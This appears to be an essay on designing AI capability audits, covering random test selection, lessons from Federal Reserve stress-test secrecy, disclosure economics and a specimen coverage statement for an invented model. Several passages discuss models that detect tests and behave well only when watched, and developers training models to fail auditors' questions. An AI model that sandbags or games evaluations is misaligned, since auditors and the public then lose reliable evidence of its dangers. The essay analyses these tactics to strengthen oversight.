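An auditor with continuing access should also choose its test dates at random, because a developer could behave well only until the auditors leave. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes a similar case, in which some HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update. The change was programmed to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

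The same paper shows how a clean test record can mislead. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that an AI system is malicious, and runs it through 1,000 tests before using it. If a malicious system misbehaved at random 1% of the time, a perfect record would cut the chance that the system is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. But a malicious system that could tell a test from ordinary use would also pass all 1,000, so the chance would still be even. Kovařík and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that scheme on their own, but the same arithmetic applies when a developer has trained a model to recognise the auditors' questions.

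### When some capabilities are worse than others

We have so far assumed that all ten capabilities are equally harmful and equally profitable to hide. Suppose instead that one of them is the ability to help make a pandemic weapon, and admitting to it would bring much stricter safeguards and a longer delay. If hiding it is worth $900 million, its threshold is 900/1,800, or 50%. Its chance of exposure in the pool of nine is 26.7%, which is below that threshold, so the developer hides it.

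To deter this, the auditors have to test for the capability more than 83% of the time, since 0.83 × 0.6 is about 50%. The simplest way is to test for it in every audit. They can then draw the other three tests from an announced pool of seven capabilities, which gives each of the seven a 25.7% chance of exposure. The developer hides two capabilities under either plan, but under this one neither is the pandemic weapon.

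Auditors would have good reason to test for the worst capability every time even if hiding it were no more profitable than hiding the others, because sanctions can't deter honest mistakes. If the developer had overlooked the capability, the pool of nine would reveal it only 27% of the time, compared with 60% if every audit tested for it.

Dividing the tests in proportion to harm can deter less hiding than the plan above, which gives the pandemic capability one test and the other nine capabilities three. Suppose the pandemic capability accounts for half the total harm and the other nine share the rest equally. It would then get two of the four tests, and the auditors would draw two of the other nine capabilities for the remaining tests. Two different tests of the pandemic capability would raise its chance of exposure from 60% to 84%, but 60% was already enough to deter the developer from hiding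 it. Each of the other nine would have a 13.3% chance of exposure, and the developer would hide all nine, compared with only two under the plan above.

Testing capabilities in proportion to their importance fails here because tests deter a developer only once they are frequent enough, and testing more often than that adds no deterrence. An auditor should work out how often it must test for each capability to reach this threshold, then start with the capabilities where reaching it prevents the most harm per test. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, too, an auditor that anticipated the developer's response usually did better than one that divided its attention by importance alone.

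For some capabilities, no frequency of testing is enough to deter violations. In the earlier $5 billion example, a test with a sensitivity of 60% can't reach the 89% threshold even if auditors run it every time, so deterrence requires a better test or a bigger sanction.

Proportional testing is easier to justify if auditors mainly want to find capabilities that developers have overlooked. The second pandemic test doesn't deter concealment, but it cuts the chance of missing an overlooked capability from 40% to 16%. If such a capability could kill millions of people, auditors might reasonably accept more concealment of lesser dangers in exchange for that reduction.

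### The dispute over secrecy in bank stress tests

American bank regulators have argued for years about how much to reveal before a test. The Federal Reserve runs an annual stress test on the largest banks. It imagines a severe recession, uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses, and bases part of the bank's capital requirement on the result. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by about 30%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

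A bank that knew the Federal Reserve's stress-test models exactly could buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, and pass the test without becoming safer. Until 2018 the Federal Reserve published only a broad description of the models. From 2019 it gave more information on certain equations and showed how the models worked on hypothetical loans, but it still didn't reveal them fully, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

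*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that secrecy can discourage investments that would benefit society. Banks that don't know how the regulator will judge an investment may avoid it for fear of failing the test. The regulator can remove that fear by making the test easier. But in the model, revealing something about the test may still be better, even though disclosure leads to gaming, for instance if banks have a large appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital would do little damage.

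Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec argues that outsiders can't check the accuracy of models that regulators keep confidential. He uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to show how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources at great cost.

The Federal Reserve has moved a long way towards disclosing its stress-test models. Several business groups sued it, claiming that the secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make rules, and in 2024 it committed to revealing the models (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). In October 2025 it proposed to publish full documentation every year and invite comments. The board approved the final rules by six votes to one in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*),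 and the banking groups dropped their lawsuit that December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made much the same case as Kupiec. She argued that public comments would help correct deficiencies in the models and make them more effective and fair.

Michael Barr, who had previously held Bowman's post, cast the only vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that disclosure would make the results too optimistic, partly because banks would game the test and partly because the Federal Reserve would choose less cautious models. He also expected public consultation to make the tests stagnate, and warned of an "ossified exercise" that would give "illusory comfort". In February 2026 the board decided to keep banks' capital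 requirements unchanged until it had considered the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, cited this as evidence that the stagnation had begun.

The freeze supports Barr's point about delay, though the board intended it to be temporary. His prediction about gaming remains open because the first test under the new rules is in 2027. The final rules include a small defence against gaming. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the Federal Reserve will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count the larger loss, so a bank would gain little by preparing for only one. AI auditors could do the same by running two different tests of a capability and counting the higher score.

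Barr suggested another option in 2025, separating capital requirements from the stress test results, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks have less reason to game the test when less depends on the result. The shared safeguards for all advanced AI models, discussed earlier, would similarly reduce the incentive to game tests.

Much of the argument for disclosure also applies to AI. Because both versions of the virology test were public knowledge, Reed and colleagues could show that OpenAI had given o3 the easier one. And a developer that doesn't know what will count as dangerous might remove useful biology from its training data as a precaution, just as a nervous bank avoids a useful loan. But auditors can allow outside scrutiny and tell developers what counts as dangerous without publishing the questions themselves. Outsiders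 can criticise a test if they know its format, what skills it covers, how hard the testers tried and what score would cause concern.

Gaming the test is probably also easier for an AI developer than for a bank. A bank has to change what it owns, which may cost it money, whereas a developer that has the questions can train its model to get them wrong without changing anything else about it. AI auditors therefore have more reason than the Federal Reserve to keep part of the test secret.

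### What limits random testing in practice

Auditors can't draw a capability at random unless they have a test ready for it. They need ten tests to draw four from ten, and a good test can take months to build, particularly if it involves novices working in a real laboratory. Suppose that building a test costs three times as much as running it. For a single audit, a fixed list of four then costs 16 units and a draw from all ten costs 34. Over twenty audits the totals are 92 and 110, because the auditors build each test only once. Random testing therefore makes most sense for an auditor that examines many models, or for several auditors that share their tests, although shared tests are more likely to leak. Old tests also need replacing as models improve, so reusing tests would save less than this example suggests.

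Developers also have to grant access, and the auditors' requests can reveal which tests were drawn. If auditors ask for a version of the model that answers questions about viruses, the developer can guess that a biology test is coming. Auditors should therefore always request all the access that any test in the pool might need. Developers may object, since the pool could include tests that require permission to retrain the model.

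The auditors should receive a fixed version of the model and record a fingerprint of its contents before they draw the four capabilities to test. If the developer learns the draw before handing over the model, it can spend the next week weakening the model on exactly those four. The auditors can check the fingerprint again after the tests. The developer will certainly find out about a laboratory trial that lasts for months, but by then it can no longer change the version the participants are using.

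A developer may also work out the pattern over several audits. A secret but fixed list of four works like a random draw only until the end of the first audit, when the developer learns what was on it. Under strict rotation, the auditors don't repeat a test until they have run all ten, so the developer knows that the four capabilities just tested are safe to hide in the next audit.

Fresh random draws avoid this, but they can leave some capabilities untested for a long time. If each audit tests four of ten capabilities, any given capability has about an 8% chance of going untested through five audits, and there is a 61% chance that this happens to at least one of the ten. The auditors could guarantee every capability at least one test in five audits and draw the rest at random. They would have to keep the date of the guaranteed test secret and keep each capability's chance of being tested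 high enough for deterrence in every audit, including the one right after it was tested.

Repeated audits also make exposure more likely, because the developer has to hide the capability every time. At 24% per audit, the chance of exposure over two audits is 1 − 0.76², or 42%, well above the threshold, if the second audit is as likely to succeed as the first. But if a developer has trained its model to fail a particular test, repeating that test will probably give the same false result, so the auditors need a second kind of test for each capability. They also need to return soon, because late detection deters less.

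## Telling the public what was not tested

Auditors who test four capabilities chosen at random from a list of ten may deter a developer from hiding any of the ten, but each audit leaves six untested. If the published report mentions only the four, readers can easily conclude that the model is safer than the evidence suggests.

Suppose that before any audit, a model has a 20% chance of having a particular dangerous capability. A test reveals the capability 60% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, and the test catches 120 of them and misses 80. The 800 models without the capability all pass. Of the 880 clean results, 80 come from models that have the capability, so a clean test lowers the chance that it is present from 20% to 9.1%. If nobody runs the test, the chance stays at 20%, but a reader who assumes that the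 auditors tested everything will still put it at 9.1%.

This difference can change decisions. Suppose a government can spend $15 million now on precautions that would prevent $100 million of harm if the model has the capability. If the probability that it does is 20%, the precautions prevent $20 million of harm on average and are worth buying. An official who misreads the audit and puts the probability at 9.1% will expect them to prevent only $9.1 million, and will turn them down.

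The error gets worse over a whole list. If there are ten independent capabilities, and auditors have tested four of them with clean results, the chance that the model has at least one of the ten is

1 − (10/11)⁴ × 0.8⁶ = 0.82

where 10/11 is the chance that a capability is absent after a clean test, and 0.8 is the chance that it is absent when nobody has tested for it. A reader who assumes ten clean tests gets 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, or 0.61. Before the audit the figure was 89%, so the audit lowered it by about 7 percentage points, while this reader thinks it fell by 28. The misunderstanding is probably smaller if dangerous capabilities tend to occur together, because a clean test for one is then some evidence about the others.

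### Why silence doesn't give a developer away

A wary reader could treat any capability missing from a report as a bad sign. This works well if everyone knows the developer has a result. Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 (safest), and the public knows the developer has measured it. If readers took silence to mean an average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this argument, known as unravelling, to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

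The argument fails when readers don't know whether a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price, even when publishing it would not affect future earnings. In his model, outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has none.

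Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a formula for this situation, adapted from a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. If publishing costs nothing, it is

*q*(E(*x*) − *τ*) = (1 − *q*) ∫ *F*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running up to *τ*

Here *q* is the chance that the developer has no result, E(*x*) is the average safety score, and *F*(*x*) is the probability of a score of *x* or less. The cutoff, *τ*, is the score below which a developer stays silent. Developers that never tested raise the silent group's average safety score, while those hiding bad results lower it. At the cutoff, a developer gains nothing by publishing, because readers already assume a silent developer has that score.

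With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the formula becomes *q*(50 − *τ*) = (1 − *q*)*τ*²/200, which gives these values:

| Chance that a developer has no result | Score below which it hides a result | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31 | 55% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 80% | 47 | 11% |

If half of all developers have no result, 29% of the silent ones are hiding something, so a reader who accuses every silent developer will be wrong 71% of the time. Developers publish more when testing is common. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes the same pattern in Dye's model, where a sender that is more likely to have evidence discloses a wider range of it.

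Real companies don't follow the cutoff exactly. Bertomeu and colleagues examined managers' earnings forecasts and found a good deal of bad news that simpler models predict managers would have withheld. They attribute this to disclosure costs that vary between companies and that investors can't see.

Readers are often less suspicious than they are in the model. In experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player had private information and could choose whether to show it to another. The informed players tended to show good news and withhold bad news, but many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback. People who read AI audits will get little feedback, because a hidden capability may not come to light for years.

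*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling fails in several models of this kind because the sender can't prove that it has no evidence. An outside auditor can partly solve this by stating which capabilities it tested and which it didn't. If the auditor also has access to the developer's records, it can say whether the developer has a result of its own. Readers can then tell whether a result is missing because nobody ran the test or because somebody is withholding it, and withholding deserves more suspicion.

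### The case against publishing gaps

A list of untested capabilities could help criminals. Someone who reads that nobody tested a model for help with nerve agents learns where its safeguards may be weak. But in the example, he learns only that the chance of finding the capability is 20% rather than 9.1%, and if the model is public he can try it himself. The danger is greater for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people already have.

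Publishing the details of a test is usually more dangerous than naming an area that was not tested. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default but lists three kinds of material to consider withholding: data that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, methods that got past a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers could use to train their models. Auditors can name an untested area without revealing any of these.

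Publishing the gaps could also help developers hide dangerous capabilities. The audited company probably knows most of the gaps already because it took part in the audit, but its rivals may learn which capabilities the auditors tend to skip. If the auditors draw a new set of tests each time, last year's gaps don't help rivals predict this year's. A lasting gap, such as a danger for which nobody has built a good test, is more useful to a rival that wants to hide that danger. But publishing it also shows outside researchers and funders where a test is missing, so they can build or fund one.

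Developers may also object that a detailed account of an audit would reveal trade secrets, such as details of an unreleased model. This objection deserves some weight because developers publish less when publishing harms them. Bertomeu and colleagues also give a version of their formula that includes a fixed loss from publishing. If that loss is equivalent to 10 points on the safety scale, and half of developers have no result, the cutoff for publishing rises from 41 to 52. A rule that lets developers redact real secrets could therefore lead them to publish more bad results than a rule that requires full disclosure.

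Some readers will also take "not tested" to mean "dangerous". A developer whose auditors list six gaps may look worse than a rival whose auditors list none, even if the rival's model had fewer tests. The experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that readers would often not hold the omission against the rival. Auditors can reduce the problem by saying that a gap is not evidence of danger, but if disclosure is voluntary, developers whose auditors report gaps will still tend to be at a disadvantage. To avoid this, all auditors would need to use the same list and format.

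Most of these objections are weaker if different readers get different amounts of detail. The Canadian institute distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer itself, which may need to know every vulnerability so it can fix them. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a full report for the company's board and in some cases regulators, a lightly redacted one for other employees and relevant officials, and a public summary. The auditor would confirm that the summary is fair, and disputes over redactions would go to arbitration or a standards body. Brundage and colleagues would include the audit's scope in the public summary, though they think the details of scope are often unsuitable for publication.

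A confidential annex for the regulator could hold those details. The regulator would then know exactly which chemical tests were missing and could ask for them before a release. But the public would have to trust the regulator to act and could not check whether it had.

If even the name of an area is too sensitive to publish, auditors can still publish the number of gaps. A reader who knows only that auditors tested four of ten capabilities, with clean results, can calculate the same 82% as one who knows which four. That is enough for someone deciding how much to trust the model overall, but a health official preparing for a biological attack would need the annex.

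Auditors could also delay naming a gap. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and auditors could allow a similar period for someone to run a missing test. The delay makes sense only if someone has agreed to run the test within that period. Otherwise it just keeps people uninformed while they decide whether to adopt the model.

A reasonable default is to name every untested area in broad terms when the audit is published and keep the test questions and methods private. An entry such as "Chemical weapons: not tested" informs the public while giving very little help to a chemist with bad intentions.

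### What a coverage statement should contain

A coverage statement in an audit report sets out what the auditors tested, how well they tested it, and what they left out. Two existing checklists cover much of this information. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 papers on evaluation and interviewed experts to work out what background a reader needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and set the 28 criteria in the checklist that Reed and colleagues used.

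Neither checklist is enough by itself. STREAM applies most of its criteria to one test at a time, so a developer could describe a single chemistry test perfectly, mention no other danger, and still score well. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, and that even badly flawed tests can meet its criteria. *Audit Cards* includes a question about which aspects of a system the auditors excluded, but no standard list of dangers to check off.

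The first item should therefore be the status of every capability on a published list that all auditors use. The auditors would mark each capability as tested, partly tested or not tested, and say whether the developer has an unreleased result for it. They should also give the date of the list, since it can't include dangers nobody had thought of when it was written.

Auditors should also disclose the reason for each gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: a shortage of resources, a risk that doesn't apply to the system, and a developer's refusal to give access. Auditors may also lack a good test, or a random draw may have left the capability out. The reason matters because a refusal may be cause for suspicion, while a random omission is not. If auditors ran out of time or money, they should explain how they set priorities. France's evaluation institute advises starting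 with whatever matters most to the decision at hand, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's institute.

Auditors should then identify the exact model version and state whether they could train the model or see inside it, which safeguards were active, and how much time and computing power they had. A fingerprint of the tested version would let others check later whether the product matches it. *Audit Cards* also recommends reporting how many auditors took part and whether they had enough resources to finish the planned work.

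The statement should describe the elicitation effort, because a weak attempt leaves more doubt. A clean result lowers the 20% starting chance only to 15% if the test finds the capability 30% of the time when it is present, but to 2.4% if the test finds it 90% of the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators who refine their methods between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With that record, a reader can see whether the auditors stopped because further effort brought no improvement or because they ran out of time.

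Auditors also need to say what a negative result rules out, preferably before they see the score. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of a model taking a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than the real work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, so the testers would need to look further. One stated limitation in the example is that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers wouldn't use.

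Scores should come with a margin of error. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the threshold for concern were 85%, a developer could truthfully report that its model scored below the threshold, even though the model's true ability might be above it.

Readers also need to know who set the scope, who paid, and who could edit the text. Suppose a developer knows which of the ten capabilities its model has and steers the auditors to four that the model lacks. All four tests will find nothing, but the chance that the model has at least one of the ten stays at 89%. The model has two of the ten on average, almost always among the six untested ones, so each of those six now has about a 33% chance of being present. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope during an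 audit, because important problems may appear only once it has started. They also cite a standard called AEF-1, which covers evaluators' identity, the scope of their work, and the limits on their access and on what they may publish.

If the auditors withhold information, they should say what kind it is and who holds it. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. The auditors' statement could work the same way. It should also record anything the developer removed against the auditors' wishes.

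The last item is an expiry date and a list of events that would end the statement's validity sooner. Staufer and colleagues suggest such events as substantial further training, a change in the system's components or a new context of use. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A fixed date is also useful because attackers get better at drawing out a model's abilities even if the model stays the same.

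### What financial auditors do when they can't check everything

Financial auditors have standard ways of telling readers how much they could check. They give a clean, or unmodified, opinion if they have enough evidence that the accounts are fair. If they couldn't check something important but limited, such as the stock in one warehouse, they give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of that item. If what they couldn't check might affect the accounts as a whole, they disclaim an opinion, which means they decline to give one. They give an adverse opinion when they have enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously wrong.

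An AI auditor could use the same categories. If it tested nine of ten listed capabilities well and found nothing, it could give a favourable opinion that excludes the tenth. If it tested only four, it should describe those results but disclaim an opinion on the model as a whole. If a developer claimed its model was below a capability threshold but the auditor's tests showed it was above, the auditor would give an adverse opinion.

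The comparison with accounting is limited because accountants have detailed standards and long experience to help them decide whether a gap is serious enough for a disclaimer, and AI auditors have neither. A single untested danger may also matter more than it appears to in a list. If the only missing test is for pandemic weapons, a report qualified with "except for biology" leaves out most of what a reader wants to know, and a disclaimer would be more honest.

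### A specimen statement

Here is a short statement about Heron 2, an invented model from an invented developer called Larkfield. The first part covers eight listed capabilities.

| Capability | Status | Finding, or reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tested | Below threshold; moderate evidence that the model can't coach a novice through the laboratory steps tested; no finding on help for experts |
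| Hacking | Tested | Below threshold; moderate evidence that it can't break into well-defended networks unaided |
| Evading human oversight | Tested | Below threshold; moderate evidence that it can't evade monitors that see its actions |
| AI self-improvement | Partly tested | Below threshold on three of five planned tasks; time ran out |
| Chemical weapons | Not tested | No practical test available; Larkfield has a result of its own and has not released it |
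| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not tested | Larkfield refused to supply a version that answers such questions |
| Self-replication | Not tested | Not in this year's random draw |
| Manipulation | Not tested | Not in this year's random draw |

The second part covers the remaining items.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Version of 3 March, fingerprint on file; 20 working days; refusals switched off for biology and hacking; no access to the model's internal workings |
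| Elicitation | 300 hours of work on prompts and tools; further training for the biology tests only |
| Scope and payment | The auditors always test biology and hacking, and drew two other areas at random; Larkfield paid, and could correct facts but not conclusions |
| Withheld | Biology questions and two hacking methods; the national AI institute holds them and has confirmed that they support the findings |
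| Expiry | 3 September, or earlier if Larkfield trains the model further, adds tools or loosens a filter |
| Overall opinion | None, because half the listed capabilities are untested |

From this, a reader can estimate in two minutes the chance that Heron 2 has at least one of the eight capabilities. With the same 20% starting chance and 60% sensitivity as before, and 30% sensitivity for the unfinished tests of self-improvement, the chance is 74%. Someone who assumed eight complete and clean tests would have estimated 53%.

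The chemical entry deserves the closest attention, because Larkfield would probably have released the result if it were reassuring. Readers of an ordinary report that didn't mention chemistry couldn't have distinguished this gap from the harmless ones left by the random draw. The nuclear entry also raises questions, although a developer may have good security reasons for such a refusal.

### What evaluators report now

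Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on AI models published between October 2023 and February 2025. For each kind of information, a report got 0 for leaving it out, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it fully. Average scores were fairly good for what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and for limitations (1.30), but poor for access and resources (0.35) and for integrity (0.15), which covers how the organisation chose and paid its evaluators and what conflicts of interest they had.

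Only seven of the 20 included any information about the evaluators' access, time or computing power. Only three gave details about integrity, and those mostly concerned people hired to provide human comparison scores. None described what would make its findings obsolete.

Seven of the reports came from METR, Apollo Research and the British institute. The British institute wrote three of the seven, two of them jointly with its American counterpart. The table gives the reports' scores, with several numbers for any organisation that had several reports.

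| Information | METR (three reports) | British institute (three reports) | Apollo Research (one report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 |
| How they tested it | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Limitations | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Evaluators' expertise and background | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Access and resources | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Integrity | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

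Apollo described its tests most fully but said nothing about access or who its evaluators were. The two joint government reports had the most even scores across categories. All seven reports scored 0 on integrity, so readers could not learn from them how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

These scores measure how much the evaluators disclosed, not the quality of their work. A report that explained why it had no outside review could get full marks for review. The three-point scale is also crude, and scores varied widely between documents from the same organisation. The average scores of Google DeepMind's four reports ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

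Some of the omissions may reflect what the rules asked for. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies, and found that only eight called for reports to disclose matters of integrity and only two called for them to disclose the auditors' access and resources. One of those two was the European Union's AI Act together with a draft of its Code of Practice. The experts they interviewed gave other explanations, including a lack of time and a belief that technical detail was enough to show a report's quality. The experts also said that technical people use these reports more than policymakers, who tend to read them only for the main points. This is a good reason to put the list of gaps in a short table near the front.

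The 2026 evaluations described earlier include some of the missing information. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed that METR had limited access and that Anthropic had the right to edit the text. The British institute mentioned the tests of GPT-6 Astra that it had no time to finish. Apollo's 2026 paper on embedded evaluators doesn't report test results, so it isn't comparable on this point.

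Each of these evaluations addressed a particular question. METR, for instance, asked whether Opus 5.5 was speeding up AI research, so its results have no bearing on biological weapons. Specialists will understand that, but a member of the public who hears that METR evaluated the model may not.

A short statement of what was not tested can prevent this kind of misunderstanding. The network's *Best Practice* tells evaluators to state the scope of what they measure and acknowledge what they exclude. Near the beginning, it briefly lists its own exclusions, including tests of safeguards, tests of models that act over many steps with tools, and trials of how much a model helps people.

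Staufer and colleagues worry that fuller reporting would take time from evaluators who already have too little, especially in small organisations. But auditors know most of what goes into a coverage statement by the time they finish, such as which version they tested and how long they had. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that many of its criteria needed only a few sentences.
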